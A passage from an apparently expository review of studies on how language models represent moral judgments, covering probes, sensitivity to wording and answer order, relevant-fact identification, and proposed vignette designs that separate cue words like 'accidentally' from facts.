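| Neutral | "is morally" | 0.096 |
| Neutral | Its original ending, usually "is typically" | 0.001 |
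| Moral | "is typically" | 0.007 |

Changing the last word had a far larger effect than changing the subject. The new pairs gave a similar result for all 14 sets of features tested. With "morally" in the prompt, descriptive phrases activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Removing "morally" reduced the activation on moral phrases to between 1% and 33% of its former level.

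Ending the prompt with "ethically" activated the features about four-fifths as much as ending it with "morally", and "socially" about half as much. Starting the prompt with "Morally speaking" had hardly any effect, so the features responded mainly to the word at the point where the researchers read the hidden state. A feature that is active after "It was an accident" could likewise be detecting the word "accident".

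The models may still represent moral content despite these results. The features captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a pair, so they could easily have missed such representations. The models also chose the annotators' standard 81 to 92% of the time when a prompt asked what a phrase was "a matter of".

The researchers also wrote 23 "twins", pairs of scenarios that differ in almost nothing except who bears the consequences. In one twin, a driver sets off without fastening either a child's seatbelt, which is a moral matter, or their own, which is mainly a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral version in 90% of the twins. It could not have relied on the topic, because both versions of each twin share the same one.

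None of these tests isolates the facts that separate an accident from an assault. The moral pairs differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty, and no set varies only intent, coercion or self-defense. Such a set could be modeled on the twins. "Shoving a stranger who is attacking you" and "Shoving a stranger who is ignoring you" describe the same act and differ in one word. The more violent word, "attacking", is in the acceptable version, as "strangling" is in Dan's story.

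### Directions for moral conflicts

The harm and the circumstance are separate facts, and a model may represent their combination as more than their sum. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* examines a related question about dilemmas, in which two moral concerns conflict. In one, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony.

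The study used six moral concerns, which form 15 pairs, and had a language model write 20 dilemmas for each pair. It then trained a linear probe for each pair to separate the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences. These probes averaged 94.2% accuracy, and each probe's weights gave a direction for its pair. Other probes had already given a direction for each single concern.

Two directions define a plane, so the study measured how much of a dilemma's direction lies in the plane of its two concerns:

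S = (length of the part in the plane)² / (length of the whole direction)².

If the directions for care and authority were perpendicular, and the nurse's dilemma had a direction of length 1 with components of 0.6 and 0.3 along them, S would be 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45. S would be 1 if the dilemma's direction were entirely a combination of the care and authority directions.

The overlap was 2.7 times as large with a dilemma's actual concerns as with mismatched ones, but most of each dilemma's direction lay outside the plane. The paper interprets the remainder as a representation of the conflict itself. Dilemmas that shared a concern also had more similar directions than those that didn't (average cosine similarity 0.273 versus 0.196).

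The overlap is good evidence that the directions for dilemmas and single concerns are related. The evidence for the claim about conflict is much weaker, because random error could also produce a large remainder. Each dilemma probe had 2,049 parameters and at most 40 training texts, and each single-concern probe had 64 training texts. If random error accounted for half of the squared length of a dilemma's direction, almost all of that error would lie outside the plane, which covers only two of the 2,048 dimensions. S would then be about 0.5 at most, even if the model represented the dilemma as a perfect blend.

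The neutral sentences are also the wrong control for conflict. A probe can distinguish the nurse's story from a neutral sentence just from mentions of pain or hospital rules, without detecting that the two conflict. A better control would describe a nurse who relieves a patient's pain by following the rules, so that both concerns are present but don't conflict.

Another of the study's controls is more convincing. The directions for the six concerns partly overlap, while those for a matched set of non-moral concepts have an average similarity of only 0.013. The overlap is therefore not just a by-product of comparing any content with neutral text.

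The study also tested whether the six concerns form two groups of three, as one psychological theory predicts. It found no evidence that they do, but the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 significance threshold. There are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10. The models were also fairly small, with at most 7.3 billion parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions.

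### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Most vignettes contain little besides the morally relevant facts. The story of Dan and Omar includes the wasp only because it matters to the moral judgment. A witness statement or a complaint to an employer would also include details such as the food, the music and who arrived late, and a model would have to pick out the wasp as relevant.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models can identify what matters morally in a story. They first gave 12 published vignettes to six models and to members of the public. Each respondent listed the morally relevant features of the story, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any missing information. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

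The researchers converted these choices into a score β for each model, with the human answers set at 0. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 new vignettes, which were based on unpublished stories, contained irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. The table shows the scores for identifying the relevant features.

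| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | No significant difference from people |
| o1 | 0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |

The gaps are modest. Judges preferred Claude's answer to the human one about 41% of the time (a score of −0.35) and GPT-4o's about 58% of the time (a score of 0.33). Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features of the new stories. None of the models differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

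Kilov and colleagues infer that standard vignettes make models look more competent than they are because the morally relevant details are already picked out. This is plausible, but the new stories differed from the published ones in more than their added irrelevant details. They also lacked loaded words, which may have mattered as much, and the models could not have seen these stories in training. Adding irrelevant details to the published vignettes, and removing them from the new ones, would test whether those details caused the decline in performance.

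In both experiments, the researchers compared the models' answers with the best of several human answers to each vignette, so the human answers were also not typical. Answers from professional philosophers scored no better than those from the public, which suggests either that expertise matters little here or that the judges could not recognize it. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

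For accidents, the test would keep Dan's ignorance constant and vary how easy it is to find the sentence that states it. A model might excuse him when "he did not know Omar was behind him" is one of two sentences, but blame him when it is one of two hundred.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

A model that has learned common moral examples may judge an altered version of one as if nothing had changed. GPT-4o-mini did this with a scenario about paying off debts, one of 30 that researchers edited for *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. The final sample of 374 people rated either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

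| Original | Edited version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Took a shortcut in a marathon to win | Ran on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | … to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

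The first edit is closest to a change of intent. It replaces one letter and turns a humiliation into a service. People's average rating rose by 3.42 points, while the model's rose by 0.08.

The next table covers all 30 scenarios. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

| Respondent | Average change | Correlation between original and edited ratings | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, edited |
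|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

All four models matched people almost perfectly on the original scenarios, but their ratings changed at most about half as much as people's did. A benchmark of only the original scenarios would not have shown this difference.

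The study probably exaggerates the difference, because many of the edited scenarios are absurd. In one, someone closes an elevator door before an "elderly mosquito" can get in, and in another a man stops his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens. People's ratings of the second averaged −0.06 but varied very widely, so many people may have been unsure how to answer rather than considered the act neutral. Part of people's 2.20-point change could therefore have occurred because confusion moved their ratings toward the middle of the scale.

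That does not explain the prisoner scenario, which makes sense after the edit. The models also had little reason to treat the changes as typos, because the instructions included a warning that surprising words were not mistakes.

The researchers conclude that language models generalize from similar text rather than similar meaning. The results support this better for the two OpenAI models than for Llama and Centaur. For those two, the correlations between ratings of the original and edited versions did not differ significantly from people's after correction for multiple comparisons, although a further test found that their ratings changed in a different way from people's. The study did not include the strongest models of 2025 or any released since, so it provides little evidence of how common this failure is today.

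Edits that preserve the meaning are a useful complement to edits that change it. A model is not sensitive enough to meaning if its rating stays the same when "shame" becomes "shave", and it is too sensitive to wording if its rating changes when "cut off" becomes "removed". Using both tests helps because a model whose answers rarely changed would fail only the first, and one whose answers varied at random would fail only the second.

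### The labels and order of the answers

How a question presents its possible answers can also change a model's choice. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) asked models what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when one of two groups would die. It found that models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in some respects.

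Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and got virtually the same preferences. They then changed only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

This could happen because the original data was unbalanced. "Case 1" saved the larger group in 6,256 of the 8,342 questions about group size (75%). A program that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favor saving more lives, while one that always chose the second option would appear to favor saving fewer. With the new labels, Llama 2 chose "(B)" in almost all of its valid answers.

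Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested more models. They used 16 formats, which combined the two kinds of label with changes such as different separators or a question mark after the instructions. They also wrote clear cases, in which one option killed people and the other spared them.

| Model | Answers changed by new labels | Answers changed by swapping the scenarios | Same answer in all 16 formats | Accuracy on clear cases, "Case 1/2" | Accuracy on clear cases, "(A)/(B)" |
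|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 0% | 90% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 0.01% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 1.3% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 12.6% | 99% | 94% |

Random guessing would change about half of the answers, so Llama 2's choices in the dilemmas depended little on the people in them. The largest model was much more consistent. Some of the remaining changes must come from chance, since even an identical prompt would not always get the same answer.

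Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. This seems too strong for the 70-billion-parameter model. Swapping the scenarios made its answers inconsistent in just 4% of questions when the groups differed only in whether they were humans or pets, but in 76% when they differed only in gender. A model with no preference between men and women must still choose, and following the order of the options is no worse than choosing at random. Inconsistency is a problem when the facts should settle the answer, as they usually do when a story says that an injury was an accident.

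To cancel out a preference for one position, researchers can present the options in both orders and average the results:

P(x) = ½ × [P(choose x when x comes first) + P(choose x when x comes second)].

A model that picks the second option 90% of the time, regardless of its content, chooses x at an average rate of ½ × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 over the two orders. This correctly shows no preference for x. But a model that chose at random each time could also score 0.5, so researchers should also report the results for each order.

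The question format can affect which parts of a model seem important. Liga and colleagues had models choose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of completing a sentence. In this format, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. Heads that affect whether a model calls Dan's punch "wrong" may therefore matter less when the model chooses between two descriptions of it.

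### Four vignettes that separate a word from a fact

To find out whether a model responds to an accident or to the word "accidentally", researchers can vary them separately. The following story has two changeable parts, shown in brackets:

The host had [accidentally] burned the toast. A wasp flew over the table. Dan swung his fist and broke Omar's nose. He was aiming at [the wasp] and did not see [Omar].

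Some versions include the word "accidentally", but it always describes the toast. The deliberate version swaps "the wasp" and "Omar" in the last sentence, so that Dan was aiming at Omar and did not see the wasp. Both versions of that sentence contain the same words, so a score that only added up word values could not tell them apart.

The table shows made-up blame ratings from 0 to 10 for three models.

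| Vignette | "Accidentally" appears | Dan was aiming at | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The wasp | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | No | The wasp | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | Yes | Omar | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | No | Omar | 9 | 8 | 9 |

The effects of the fact and the word are differences between averages, like the effects of belief and outcome in Grace's story. For Model A, the fact changes blame by 7 points and the word has no effect. For Model B, the fact has no effect and the word changes blame by 5 points. For Model C, the fact changes blame by 5 points and the word by 3.

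An ordinary experiment might compare only vignette 1, an accident described with the cue word, and vignette 4, an assault described without it. The differences would be 7, 5 and 8 points, so all three models would seem to excuse accidents. The effect would seem largest in Model C, although 3 of its 8 points come from a remark about toast.

The same vignettes can test a probe. A probe that detects the word would classify only vignettes 1 and 4 correctly, while one that detects the accident would get all four right. Researchers could also use activation patching to copy activity from vignette 2 into vignette 4. If the model then blamed Dan less, the word could not be the reason, because neither vignette contains it.

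A model might ignore "accidentally" when the word describes toast but still rely on it when it describes the punch. A harder set could drop the first sentence and add one at the end, in which Dan either says that he hit Omar accidentally or says nothing. If Dan was aiming at Omar, his claim is a lie, so it should not lower the blame and might raise it.

The design also works for other circumstances, as long as the cue word appears in a harmless place.

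| Circumstance | Cue word in a harmless place | Two versions of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | The host taught a self-defense class. | Omar attacked Dan first. / Dan attacked Omar first. |
| Coercion | Heavy rain had forced the host to move the party indoors. | A man had threatened to beat Dan unless he hit Omar. / A man had threatened to beat Dan if he hit Omar. |
| Consent | The host had consented to loud music. | Omar had agreed to box with Dan but not with Leo. / Omar had agreed to box with Leo but not with Dan. |

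Each circumstance would need dozens of stories, because a model could learn to associate "aiming at Omar" with wrongdoing without inferring what Dan knew. People should rate the same vignettes, since a word like "accidentally" might influence their judgments too.
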